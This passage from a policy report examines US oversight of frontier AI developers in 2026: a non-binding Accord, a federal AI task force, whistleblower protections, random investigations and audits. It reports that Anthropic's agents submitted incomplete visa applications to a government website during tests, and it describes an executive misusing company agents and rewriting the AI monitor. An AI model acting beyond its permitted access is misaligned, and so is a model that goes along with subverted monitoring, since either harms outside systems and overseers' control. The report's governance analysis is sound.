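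The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring note that the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. A signatory that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might investigate if the company told customers that it had kept its promise.

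In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai says the Accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so it stands to gain if developers have to use accredited auditors. But the question is fair, because the Accord's summary of the auditor's job doesn't settle who would recheck the work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that on 4 October Trump chose Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its three vice chairs.

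The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they should be ready around mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defence official and vice chair, will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, although the Force's leaders had just told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

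That warning came after a case involving Anthropic. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website, and used the case to explain why the Force is considering compulsory incident reports. Two Democratic members of Congress are sceptical of the effort. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity.

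By early December the Force had met the signatories and set a deadline for the outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline makes the promise more definite, but missing it still wouldn't break any law.

The government would also need experts to judge the auditors' work, and it has few. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the federal centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politicians could soften the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more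 money.

### When the suspect runs the company

The people who maintain a developer's AI monitor answer to managers, who answer to the chief executive. If he misuses the company's agents, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, he can also have somebody rewrite the monitor's instructions. A security officer who noticed this would have to report the chief executive to a manager who answers to him.

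Employees who can safely go to a regulator provide a check that the organisation doesn't control. Kwon and Casper think people inside a company may be the only reliable source of information about violations in its internal use of AI. Staff can also reveal that an auditor accepted a false document or that a board committee ignored an accurate one.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation. Directors and senior officers see the reports at least once a quarter, but a report that accuses one of them doesn't go to that person. This covers the case of the security officer's boss's boss, unless another director tells him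 about the report.

The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who comes across the chief executive's instructions while repairing a server has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which isn't written for this kind of danger. Staff outside the definition can still learn company secrets, so the narrow wording mostly discourages people who already know something from reporting it. RAISE gives staff no protection of its own.

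AI agents may also leave fewer people who could report wrongdoing. If agents do work that once needed 20 accomplices, perhaps only one person can come forward. This makes it more important for someone outside the wrongdoer's control to keep the agents' logs.

### Why a regulator should sometimes investigate without a complaint

Even where retaliation is illegal, a manager can retaliate quietly through dull assignments or a lukewarm reference. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) extends to such cases its advice that the shop's owner should sometimes inspect the till when nobody has complained.

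Suppose a manager is thinking of falsifying safety records, and one engineer would know. She can complain confidentially to a regulator. The manager can't see the complaint, but he can see whether investigators arrive, and he warns her that he will retaliate against her if they do. If the regulator investigates every complaint and almost nothing else, their arrival practically proves that she complained. He also rarely has to carry out the threat, because it keeps her quiet and the investigators rarely come.

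In the paper's numerical example, converted here into pounds, the manager gains £5,000 by falsifying the records and loses £10,000 if the regulator investigates him while he is guilty. Every £1,000 of harm he does to the engineer costs him £20,000, because retaliation is risky. She values an investigation of a guilty manager at £4,000 if she reported him and at £1,000 if she didn't. A threat of slightly more than £4,000 of harm is then enough to silence her.

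| What the regulator investigates | Manager's average loss if he cheats and silences her | His average loss if he cheats and lets her complain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every complaint, and 1% of cases without one | £910 | £10,000 | He cheats and silences her |
| Every complaint, and 6% of cases without one | £5,630 | £10,000 | Cheating doesn't pay |
| 55% of complaints, and 6% of cases without one | £5,840 | £5,500 | Cheating doesn't pay |

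The first two rows differ because of the extra random investigations. To keep his threats believable, the manager now has to carry out an expensive punishment 6% of the time even though she said nothing.

The last row shows why a regulator might ignore some complaints in order to receive more of them. Some managers will cheat anyway, perhaps because they gain more than £5,000. Such a manager would still silence the engineer under the policy in the second row, since that is cheaper than letting her complain, but under the policy in the last row it is cheaper to let her complain, so the regulator hears about him.

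An official who ignored a complaint that turned out to be true would struggle to explain that to the public. For a serious danger, it is probably better to investigate every complaint and add more random investigations, though these take up honest people's time. Random investigations also give cover to malicious employees who make false complaints, so a complaint shouldn't count as proof.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that the amount of misconduct cannot be inferred from the number of complaints under a single policy, because silence could mean that everybody is honest or that everybody is frightened. They suggest that a regulator first make investigations random enough for people to start complaining, then raise the investigation rates for cases with and without complaints by the same proportion. This reduces misconduct without making informers easier to identify.

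Outside evaluators could use the same idea by interviewing a random selection of staff each week. A manager who read a damaging report would then have dozens of suspects, whereas OpenAI would have only five if it approved five employees to speak to its assessors and a damaging fact got out.

### Whether disclosure gives away secrets

In their April 2026 paper on internal use, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose four kinds of information about the models they use for important internal work: what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply, and who governs their use. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. Developers object that regulators and the public don't need much of this kind of information and that competitors would be eager to have it. Charnock and colleagues take this objection seriously.

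If a company revealed that it had moved half its computing power from serving customers to internal research, its rivals would learn its plans and might speed up their own research to keep pace. Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the details confidential and publishing some facts after a short delay. They note that companies already publish some sensitive facts voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff became about four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

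Regulators can also leak trade secrets, through a security breach or a freedom-of-information request. Kwon and Casper reply that bank, nuclear and drug regulators have handled such secrets for years, though handling them safely requires secure buildings and trained people. The small American testing centre may not be able to afford either.

A company that expects criticism may also avoid looking for problems, so that it has nothing to disclose. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend starting with four questions that they think would do a lot of good at little cost to the company:

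- What worrying behaviour does it monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of the changes to how it trains its best models does a human expert review, and how?

A developer could still give false or flattering answers. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could embarrass the company later, but they accept that somebody has to check the answers. They point to a METR report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It was the first assessment of the risks of internal use across several companies.

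### Whether audits turn into paperwork

Miranda Bogen worked on responsible AI at Meta and now leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If nobody has to act on the problems an audit finds, the developer can put the auditor's name on its website and carry on as before.

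Audits may also check the wrong things. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a company has a policy on alerts but may never ask how the company handled recent ones. Large developers might welcome expensive audits that smaller competitors can't afford. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote warns about such "regulatory moats" and about auditors who come to side with the industry. It adds that companies' own proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may overlook harm to civil rights.

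SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. A law could also require auditors to test controls instead of reading about them, and to interview staff the company didn't choose. It could set a deadline for fixing each serious fault and make the developer stop using the affected model if it missed the deadline. Companies would then fight auditors harder over which faults count as serious, so they would need a way to appeal.

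Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte. It would require the leading developers to have outside evaluators working inside them, and OpenAI supports it. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the next House of Representatives would also require companies to fix the problems the evaluators find.
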